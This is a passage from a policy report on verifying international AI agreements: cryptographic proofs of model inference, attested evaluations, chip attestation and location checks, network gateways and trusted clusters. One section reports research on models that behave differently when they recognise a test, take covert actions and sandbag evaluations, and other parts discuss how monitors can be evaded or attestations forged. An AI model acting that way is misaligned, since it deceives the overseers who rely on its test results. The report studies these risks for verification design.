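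The software also needs an audit before rivals can rely on it. Anthropic proved the security of the protocol in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean that the theorem covers. Everyday checks use a faster verifier in C++, which has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to check the Lean statements by hand. A could reduce the risk by using the slow verifier for the few most important proofs. B's concern is that an error in the proving program, which nobody has formally verified either, might put information about the weights into the proofs.

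A also needs to know that the commitment belongs to the model that passed the tests. If B hands over a commitment and proves that its replies match it, A learns only that B has used the model it committed to. The people who run the tests should compute the commitment themselves, or watch it being computed, and should test the whole-number version if that is the one B will serve. B needs a new commitment each time it updates the model, and the agreement would have to say which updates require new tests.

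### Exact proofs and cheaper ones

With Solberg's system, Sable, B would serve a whole-number model from the start. Each proof covers the whole reply, including the random sampling and the point at which the model stopped. On one GPU, Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open model with 32 billion weights. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are much larger (135 megabytes for 4,096 tokens) and are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public, and for auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

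Sable also gives an idea of how much speed and quality B would lose by serving a whole-number model. With 32 replies in progress at once, the model generates text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version. The whole-number Qwen2.5-32B matches the ordinary model's first choice at 86.3% of positions. Converting two newer Qwen models lowered their scores on a standard test of general knowledge by about a point and a half. After conversion, one of them, Qwen3-32B, opened 527 of 1,319 answers to mathematics problems in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. That change isn't dangerous, but it shows that conversion can alter a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy, which is a good reason to run the safety tests again afterwards.

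Song instead leaves the serving software unchanged. The provider commits to the weights, the hidden instructions and the sampling rule, and records intermediate results as the model runs. It then proves only a random sample of the steps, each within a tolerance for rounding. Song argues that this solves another problem with whole-number proofs. If the converted model and the served one sometimes give different results, an honest provider sometimes cannot produce a proof, and each failure reveals a little about what happened inside the model.

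This approach gives a weaker guarantee. At the default setting, the proof shows only that less than about half of the computation was wrong. To bring that down to a tenth, the provider must prove 2,073 steps instead of 315, which takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The default was meant for companies that might substitute a cheaper model to save money, and an agreement between states would need a stricter setting. The evidence so far also comes from small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time in a less demanding setting. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which also proves a random sample of a model's layers, reports only a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

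Proofs of this kind are improving quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, rerunning sampled replies takes far less computing power than proving them and works with models as companies serve them. Proofs are more attractive where the two sides cannot agree on where to do the rerun.

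### Running a secret test on secret weights

Knowing which model is in use helps A only if A trusts that model's test results. Normally a developer publishes a score and everyone else takes its word for it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching to the score a zero-knowledge proof that the developer's private weights produced the test answers.

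FlashProve would suit some tests of this kind. The answer in a multiple-choice test can be a single token, which is what FlashProve checks by default. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about two and a half hours for 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each. A test in which the model spends hours using software tools is far beyond what FlashProve can handle.

But whoever runs the model sees the test questions. A can withhold the questions until B has committed to the weights, but A would have to write new ones for the next test, and it could never send questions that contain dangerous knowledge.

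The alternative is the exchange Harack describes, in which an agreed program runs on both sides' private material and releases only the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with confidential computing, in which the chip hides data and code from the machine's operator. After A and B agree on the program, the chip signs an attestation that it is running exactly that program. Once each side has checked the signature, B sends its encrypted weights and A sends its questions. The program runs the test, deletes the weights and questions, and releases the score with commitments to both. Anyone can later see which model got which score on which test, without seeing the model or the test. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

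The commitment to the weights makes it possible to check whether the test score applies to the model a customer used. The score applies if a later proof or rerun shows that the customer's reply came from weights with the same commitment.

Both sides have to limit what the program releases. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information about B's weights. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about ten bits, and a transcript of the model's answers could carry far more. A would like the transcripts because they help explain surprising results, so the two sides have to negotiate how much the program releases. They can limit the total for the whole agreement, since the bits from repeated tests add up.

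The hardware is the weakest part of this design. Anyone who can break the chip's protection can read the other side's secrets or forge a score, and in an agreement between states, one party may physically hold the chip. A trusted cluster, which both sides have inspected and guard together, could run the same program with less reliance on the chip maker. The pilot by OpenMined and its partners showed that such an exchange can work between organisations that trust each other reasonably well, but no two rival governments have tried one yet.

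### What A can establish about a model

Some properties of a model are facts about a file or a computation, and A can in principle get proof of them. Others concern how the model would behave in situations nobody has tested. The table assumes that B cooperates and that the hardware and cryptography work as intended.

| Property | How firmly A can know it | Basis | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
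| Identity of the weights | Proved | A matching commitment, or a proof that ties a reply to the committed weights. Reruns give a very good estimate. | Replies outside the sample, and other models that B runs |
| Size | Proved | A count of the weights in a shared facility. A FlashProve proof also reveals the architecture. | How capable a model of that size is |
| Training data | Estimated | Sampled reruns of the training record and tests of memorisation | Small amounts of undeclared data |
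| Score on a fixed test | Proved | A zero-knowledge proof for short tests, or an attested run for longer ones | Whether the score reflects the model's full ability |
| Presence of a safeguard | Presence proved, effect estimated | A commitment that includes the safeguard, followed by attempts to get past it | Attempts that the testers did not think of |
| Absence of a dangerous ability | Not established | Failure on every test so far | Better prompts, tools or further training |

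The safeguard may not be in the model's weights. If a company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, the identity check covers the refusals too. But a company can also put a separate filter in front of the model. A proof about the weights doesn't cover that filter, so B could switch it off without changing the commitment. Song leaves external filters out of the first version of FlashProve-Next and suggests that a provider make a separate commitment for each. Even then, A would know only that the filter ran and would need tests to find out how well it works.

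The problem in the last row matters most for an agreement about dangerous models, and no proof system will fix it. Suppose A's testers ask the model to complete a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but only for attempts like the ones A made. A different prompt, a search tool or a week of work by an expert could make the rate much higher, and the 300 failures are little evidence of whether they would.

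### Why a correctly run test can mislead

Proving that the model in use has the same weights as the tested model does not guarantee that it will behave as it did in the tests, because a model can behave differently when the situation looks like a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured how well models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one example of each kind, it would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Gemini and the humans both did better when the model in the transcript was carrying out a task with tools than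 when it was only chatting, which is unfortunate because many of the most serious safety tests involve tools.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from its user, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But in its written reasoning, the model often mentioned that it was probably being tested. When the researchers varied the model's awareness of being tested, it took covert actions more often when that awareness was lower. So some of the improvement may exist only under test conditions.

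The problem has probably grown since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In an agreement between states, B may be behind this, because it may want its model to look weaker than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers would notice. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify those. Questioning the models failed when one convincingly imitated a weaker model. Examining their internal workings was promising at first but not dependable.

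Further training worked best. When the second team trained the underperforming models on a single correct example of the task, the models recovered their full performance. Such an improvement does not reliably show cheating, because the same training sometimes improved honest models too. This may not matter much to A, because the agreement is about what the model can do, and a score after this training is a better guide to that than an earlier score, whatever B intended.

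The confidential tests described above will therefore miss some of what a model can do if they only put questions to it and count the answers. A should ask for a testing program that can also fine-tune a temporary copy of the weights, test the copy and delete it. B would have to accept a longer and more intrusive test, which needs more computing power inside the protected facility. A can also send test requests, disguised as ordinary ones, through B's public service and compare the replies with those from the formal test. If the weights are provably the same but the model behaves worse in public, A knows that the formal test cannot be trusted.

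## Security features built into AI chips

When A tests B's model through confidential computing, both sides rely on an attestation that a chip has signed. A chip could sign similar statements about its everyday work, such as which model it ran last week. It could also help show which country it is in. Baker and colleagues list such built-in features as the first of their six layers of verification, and think these features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Some versions are already common because they protect chips against ordinary hackers.

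### From a secret key to a signed report

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. During manufacture, the maker stores a private key in the chip where no software should be able to read it. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, every Nvidia data-centre chip leaves the factory with such a certificate.

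When B switches on the chip, the chip first runs a small program that nobody can change after manufacture. This program checks that the next piece of firmware carries the maker's signature, and stops if it does not. That piece checks the one after it, and so on until the chip is ready for work. This procedure, called secure boot, keeps out firmware that the maker never approved. But an old approved version may have a known flaw, so A also needs to know which version is running. In a step called measurement, the chip therefore computes a fingerprint of each piece as it loads and stores the fingerprints where later software cannot alter them.

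A now asks the chip for a report and includes a new random number in the request. The chip signs the fingerprints together with that number, so B cannot reuse an old report. A then checks the certificate, the signature and the number, and compares the fingerprints with a list of correct ones. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* describes reference lists for Nvidia's chips that are tied to particular firmware versions, and an online Nvidia service that verifies the hardware.

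If everything matches, A knows that a genuine chip was running known firmware when it answered. A still knows nothing about B's model.

### A signed record of a chip's work

Confidential computing can extend the check from the firmware to the program. In an AI server, an ordinary processor loads the program and passes the heavy arithmetic to the AI chips. With confidential computing switched on, the processor runs the program in a protected area that the server's operator cannot read or change, and signs a report that includes the program's fingerprint. The program checks the AI chip's own report before sending the chip any data, and everything they then exchange is encrypted.

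Baker and colleagues suggest that AI chips could also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. Suppose protected software on B's servers records the time, the amount of computation, and fingerprints of the code, weights and data whenever a job starts or finishes. The chip signs each entry, which also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so removing an entry leaves a detectable gap. B keeps the log and gives A only commitments to it. If the fingerprint of the weights matches the commitment from the day of the tests, A knows the job used the tested model. A FlashProve proof gives similar assurance for one stretch of text, but a signature takes almost no GPU time.

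Chips already count much of what the log would need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and the data passing between chips. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari thinks adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter a chip's work but the least secure against a determined opponent.

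Establishing what the fingerprints mean is harder. A may recognise the fingerprint of a common training program, but that program will train whatever model B gives it. A therefore needs software that can find the model and the data in the chip's memory, even if B has tried to disguise them. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem. The log also has no entries for any period when B ran the chip with its protections off, so A would have to account for that time in another way.

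### Finding a chip by signal delay

The time a chip takes to answer a request also limits how far away it can be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark servers", whose positions the verifier knows. To check whether a chip is in Malaysia, for example, a landmark server in Singapore sends it a random number, the chip signs and returns the number, and the server times the exchange.

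Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is no further than

5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

from the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. (A radio signal travels about one and a half times as fast as light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km.)

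The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the limit. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer as long as the private key stays in the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. With several servers, A can narrow the chip's location to the area where the circles around them overlap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rates signal delay as the most promising way to locate AI chips, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s.

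The method can reveal only a chip's general location, which makes it less intrusive than an inspection. But A cannot tell from a 1,000-km circle whether the chip is in a declared data centre or a hidden one in the next province. To place the chip within 10 km, the server would need a reply in a tenth of a millisecond, which leaves hardly any time for the chip to sign it. If no reply comes, the chip might be broken, switched off or gone, and someone has to go and look.

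### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check on the AI chips it exports. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, after reports that smugglers were getting restricted chips into China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

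The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Exporters might not have to use signal delay. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which also allows periodic inspections and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection unless it is random or comes at very short notice. This seems right, and it also applies to inspections under an agreement between states. Infobae's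 *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that signals from the chip were the cheapest option.

Nvidia already sells chips that can do this. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. Data-centre operators install a small open-source program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud (NVIDIA, 2026). Before the launch, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the location feature would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. PC Gamer doubted, in *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, that the feature could do more than identify the country. The service works on three generations of chips, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia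 Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not for the oldest, which includes the H100.

At first, customers could choose whether to use the service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would therefore do little against smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips, though a single very large data centre can hold that many. Infobae's *Nvidia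 exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also inspect chips in person after delivery.

Companies can run location checks on commercial chips, at least where the owner cooperates. But Nvidia designed this system to help its customers with US government audits, and the act covers only chips that leave the country. China would learn nothing from either about the chips in American data centres. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because a company in another country can rent it over the internet.

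### Chips that need permission to run

The features described so far only give A information. With offline licensing, the chip also stops working unless someone renews its permission.

Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which the chip generates a random number and a licensing authority signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits, then counts down the allowance as it works. An allowance of 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about a month at full speed. The operator can load each new licence from a memory stick, so the chip never needs a network connection. Petrie would spread about 10,000 copies of the checking circuit across the chip, each controlling some essential function. Each copy needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 1% of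 an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari judges that on-chip metering of this kind still needs research, and cites a review that found no working prototypes.

Requiring AI chips to have regularly renewed licences would help a government stop smuggling, because a stolen chip would stop working within weeks even if nobody found it. In an agreement between rivals, though, whoever signs the licences could shut down much of the other side's AI during a dispute about something else, such as trade or Taiwan. By then, hospitals, banks and the armed forces might depend on those chips. A thief who stole the signing key could also issue licences to anyone.

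Baker and colleagues urge caution with any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. Licences make this awkward because a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed. If every renewal needs signatures from both A and B, either can shut down the other's chips by not signing. If B can renew its own licences, the scheme does not restrain B. The two states could give the decision to a group that includes neutral countries, but they would have to trust that group with the power to switch off their data centres. It would be simpler to leave enforcement out of the chip and use the hardware only to produce evidence.

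The United States has not clearly settled on that course. Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act would let the government find a diverted chip but not disable it. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. Reuters had already reported in 2025 that he planned to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia opposes any requirement to put such a "kill switch" in its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). China could reasonably suspect that a location check it accepts now will later become an off switch. IAPS itself mentions that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places.

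### Suspicion of the chip's maker

China has already accused Nvidia of building location tracking and remote shutdown into its chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a statement by the Chinese cyber regulator, which had questioned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had both functions. Nvidia denied the accusation in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", and its security chief wrote that there was no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

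The statement, as Schneier quotes it, contains no evidence of a hidden function in the H20. But China had some reason to worry, since members of Congress had proposed mandatory location tracking a few months earlier. Garattoni, in *EUA incluem rastreador espião em servidores de IA, diz agência*, relays a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to see whether buyers resold them to China. In December 2025, news came out that Nvidia had built optional location software, which the company announced openly.

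An agreement would give China a second reason to distrust Nvidia's chips. A state that runs foreign chips worries that they will be used to spy on it or will stop working, and a state that relies on attestations from foreign chips also worries that the attestations will be false. If China wanted to check an American data centre, it would depend on signed reports from chips designed by an American company, with certificates issued by that company. The US government could order the company to certify a false key or approve firmware that signs false reports. China could compare the fingerprints itself instead of using Nvidia's online service, but it would still depend on Nvidia's certificates.

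The United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips. If Chinese developers moved to Huawei's processors, the United States would have to rely on keys and firmware from a company under Chinese jurisdiction to check China's compliance. Each side would then have a chip industry that could help it cheat. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification.

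Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the part of a system that holds its cryptographic keys and checks its firmware. Experts from both states could read such a design and agree that it contains nothing harmful. They would then have to confirm that the factory had followed the design.

To check that chips match the agreed design, inspectors could pick some at random from working data centres, remove their layers one at a time, photograph the circuits under a microscope and use software to compare the images with the design. This destroys the chips, but the sample can be small. If the maker had altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same formula as for training segments. Destroying 300 chips out of 100,000 is a loss of 0.3%.

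The comparison is the difficult part. Baker and colleagues list it as an open research problem, and some alterations may not show up in the images. Nvidia would be very reluctant to publish the full design of a chip with 80 billion transistors, and nobody could read all of it. The two sides might agree to publish only the small security circuits, but they would then need to make sure that the rest of the chip, which would stay secret, could not interfere with those circuits. Scanning cannot show whether the maker kept copies of the private keys. Inspectors from both states might have to watch the keys being made, or each chip could generate its own key in a circuit that both sides had examined.

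### When the prover owns the building

Someone who takes a chip apart can extract its secrets, even if the chip was honestly made. Since 2025, university researchers have shown that a person with physical access to a server and fairly cheap equipment can defeat some of the confidential-computing protections now on sale. In some cases, the researchers obtained keys used to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can use an ordinary computer to produce a report that appears to come from protected hardware. The makers of the affected processors have said that they do not claim their products resist this kind of attack.

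That is a reasonable position for the usual customer, a company that rents a server and wants to keep its data from the cloud provider's staff. The provider has guards and cameras, and would lose business if caught attacking its customers' machines. In an agreement between states, B owns the building, employs the guards and can practise for years on identical chips. Harack doubts that current chips would hold out against such an opponent, as do Scher and Thiergart, and the attacks since 2025 support that doubt. For now, A should treat an attestation from a chip that B alone controls as B's own declaration, which is useful but still needs checking.

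The security of the rest of the server matters too. In October 2026 Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reported that the security company Eclypsium had remotely tampered with an Nvidia computing platform to alter a model's weights in memory. In one demonstration, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home. The attack worked only with certain protections switched off, and Nvidia said that strong memory protections block it. But B configures its own servers, so A's check must cover those settings as well as the AI chip's firmware.

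A can make forgery harder. If each chip has its own key, B has to break into every chip whose reports it wants to forge. Doing that to thousands of chips would take many people, any of whom might talk. A can also put seals on the servers, keep cameras running and examine a few machines at each visit. Ansari argues that an agreement needs hardware that shows signs of tampering, not hardware that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspectors also rely on signs of tampering. This standard is much easier to meet, but it works only if inspectors can visit often enough to find a broken seal before the violation has done its damage.

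### How long new chips take to spread

A better design helps only once it is in most of the chips in use. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and that widespread adoption would take another four years. If work began at the start of 2027, the new chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Location checks are available sooner because they can run as software on some existing chips.

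The second part of the estimate depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. If the total computing power in use doubles every year and all new chips have the new design, the old chips would provide at most about 6% of the total after four years. If the total grew by only 30% a year, they could still provide 35%.

Even 6% of ten million chips would be 600,000, and about 10,000 H100s at typical efficiency can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month. A would therefore have to monitor the old chips in some other way long after the new ones became normal.

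Delaying development of these mechanisms also carries a risk. A change to one company's design can reach much of the world's supply only because few companies design and make advanced AI chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the mechanisms would take to develop. Baker and colleagues say that states may have to replace insecure chips altogether. The alternative is to monitor chips with devices attached from outside, and some versions of this approach would not require new chips.

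## Network monitors and computing facilities both sides trust

No single chip can train a large model quickly enough to be useful, so B's chips have to send each other data. B must also send the results out of the building to use them elsewhere. A can monitor both kinds of traffic with network taps, devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing between machines. Baker and colleagues count taps as the second of their six layers of verification. Taps may suit rivals better than features inside a chip, because A and B can build a simple device for this one purpose without relying on the chip's designer.

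### What the amount of traffic reveals

In large-scale training, groups of chips usually work on different data at the same time. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups then combine their changes so that they all continue with the same model. If the model has one trillion weights and each change takes two bytes, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes (TB). Sending it over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second takes 160 seconds, and a training run may need many thousands of these exchanges. A model's 1,000-token reply is about 4 kilobytes, which crosses the same link in less than a millionth of a second.

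A could therefore limit how fast data can enter or leave each group of chips, an idea that Scher and Thiergart explore. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 chips as one machine. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, the rack's replies come to about 0.6 megabytes a second. If A allows ten times that, to leave room for prompts and overheads, one exchange of 2 TB would take almost four days. B could still train a model inside a single rack, but 72 chips as fast as an H100 would need more than eleven years for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

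Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce this traffic, because they want to train one model across several distant data centres. Groups of chips can train separately for many steps before combining their changes, and they can compress what they send. If they combined every 100 steps instead of every step, and compression made each exchange ten times smaller, average traffic would fall by a factor of 1,000. The exchanges for a 10,000-step run would then take less than six weeks under the same limit, so the limit would no longer be much of an obstacle.

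Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training spread over many sites will lose little efficiency. On that assumption, a bandwidth limit can slow a violation but cannot rule it out, so A also needs to know what the traffic contains.

### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. B could still run a secret job on its chips, but would find it hard to get the results out unnoticed. The gateway sits just inside the point where B decrypts internet traffic, so it normally handles readable text. If B also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway fingerprints the encrypted messages and B keeps the keys for later checks.

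As traffic passes, the gateway computes a commitment to each group of packets (the small units in which networks send data). It sends A only the commitments, and B stores the messages. Later, A picks some commitments at random, and B sends the matching prompts and replies to a trusted cluster. The cluster reruns the model, rebuilds the packets and checks whether they produce the same commitments.

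A commitment hides a message only if A cannot guess the message. A typical model chooses each token from about 200,000 options. If each commitment covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, A could compute all 200,000 possible commitments and find the one that matches. The paper therefore recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message, or making one commitment for every 100 packets or so. Larger groups also save storage, but they take longer to check. A commitment to a month of traffic would take a month of computing to check.

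If 100,000 chips sent every token in its own message, B would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. Packaging the tokens less wastefully could cut the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

Neither side would trust a gateway that the other had built. They might not trust a jointly ordered one either, because methods for checking how a chip was made are not yet good enough against a capable state. The design therefore does not require both sides to trust the same processor. It relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre into two copies and contain no electronics to tamper with. A splitter on the line that carries the commitments to A gives B a copy of everything A receives. B can compute the same commitments itself and confirm that nothing else is on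 the line. Other splitters let each side watch the components it does not trust.

The gateway also has to stop B from hiding messages in the technical details of the traffic, so it replaces those details with random values and sends packets on a fixed schedule. If one side chose the random values, it could hide messages in them, so both sides generate them together. Each side picks a number and gives the other a commitment to it. After both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither can steer the result, because each chose before seeing the other's number.

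### What the gateway leaves unproven

The biggest gap comes from nondeterminism. If honest replies can differ slightly from a rerun, the trusted cluster has to accept small differences, which can carry hidden information. The paper estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to about 40 megabits a second, enough to carry a 1 TB model out in under three days. This worst case assumes that the chips are fully busy and B controls all the replies. Software that reproduces replies exactly would close most of the gap.

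Random checks can also miss a small violation. According to the paper, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a problem if 0.1% of the records are false. But a 2 TB model is less than two millionths of the 1,260 petabytes that B stores in a year, so 3,200 checks would find it only about once in 200 times. A would need around 1.9 million checks for a 95% chance of finding it. The checks would have to be automatic, but if each one reran 1,000 tokens, a single chip running 2,000 tokens a second could do them all in 11 days.

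Even perfect records of the traffic would not show that the chips had done nothing else. To detect secret jobs with short answers, A needs separate evidence of how much work the chips did, such as power sensor readings. The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave, but a computer can leak data by radio or through its power supply. The paper relies on physical monitoring of the site to prevent this.

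The design still needs testing on real hardware. A simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The components are more mature than that comparison suggests. Stock exchanges already use fast taps to record trades, and Deutsche Börse, which runs the German stock exchange, has installed dozens.

### Monitors next to the chips

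A tap inside the data centre could pick up signs of the secret job itself. The best-known design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a second "guarantee processor". All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which checks it against agreed rules. It can also sign its reports, so the guarantee processors on thousands of chips can jointly support a claim about, for example, the total FLOP used in a training run.

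Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest replacing the network interface controller, the existing part of an AI server that connects its chips to the network. The guarantee processor would then sit in the path of the data, and A would not have to trust the AI chip. The parties could update the rules later, but only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance approved.

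If A only wants evidence, the enclosure just has to show signs of tampering. If B has promised not to use its chips in certain ways, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently when someone breaks in. Otherwise B could remove the guarantee processor and use the chip in those ways anyway. But disabling the chip brings back the worry about a remote off switch, and a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

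A monitor closer to the chip captures more of the work but must handle more data. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between an AI chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, at terabytes a second. Manufacturers keep some of these connections secret and put the memory in the same package as the chip, so a tap there would require a redesign. Traffic between servers is closer to 100 gigabytes a second and uses more open equipment, but A would see less of the work. One tap would still fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record only a sample or analyse the data immediately.

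Interpreting the data is harder still. Nobody has yet shown how to use the traffic between chips to confirm that the chips ran only the declared program. A could rerun some of the small programs that B's servers send to the chips and check that each does what B claims. But working out from thousands of these small programs what the whole cluster was doing is an unsolved problem.

### Digital perimeters

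In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues instead draw a digital perimeter around a group of machines, a boundary that data cannot cross without A noticing. B could cut the machines off from all networks and carry files in and out on drives, or use network equipment that makes commitments to all the traffic, much as the gateway does.

Another option is to encrypt everything that leaves the building with two keys, one from each side. B could then train a model but could not take out a usable copy until A handed over its key. Under the agreement to test models before release, A would hand it over once the model had passed. This is a stronger guarantee than a record of the traffic, but it has the same drawback as chip licences, because A could withhold its key during an unrelated dispute.

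B could also nest perimeters, with one around each pod (a group of dozens or hundreds of chips that work together) and another around the whole building. Hidden traffic would then have to get past both. Harack and colleagues think it impractical to record everything the chips in a pod send each other, so they would monitor only what enters and leaves the pod. With pods of 72 chips, B's 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 pod monitors, compared with up to 100,000 FlexHEG enclosures.

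One advantage of FlexHEG is that each chip carries its own monitor. A perimeter works only while both sides watch the site, which is awkward for military chips because B may want to hide their location. Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting and sealing a small data centre in a shipping container, though they call the idea highly speculative. B could then move the container anywhere as long as its sensors kept reporting.

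### The trusted cluster

A trusted cluster compares the fingerprints A receives from the gateway with B's records, without showing A the records. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, A supplies, secures and operates the machines, because A has to rely on the result. B controls the room, because B's secrets are inside, and can shield it against radio signals, supervise A's operators and search them for storage devices when they leave.

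Harack and colleagues would put the cluster in a neutral mutually verified data centre, located in a neutral country under a third state or an international body. Both sides would inspect the hardware and monitor it afterwards, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might keep the right to wipe the machines if it feared an attack. The host country could still seize the building, so the two sides might prefer several facilities in different countries.

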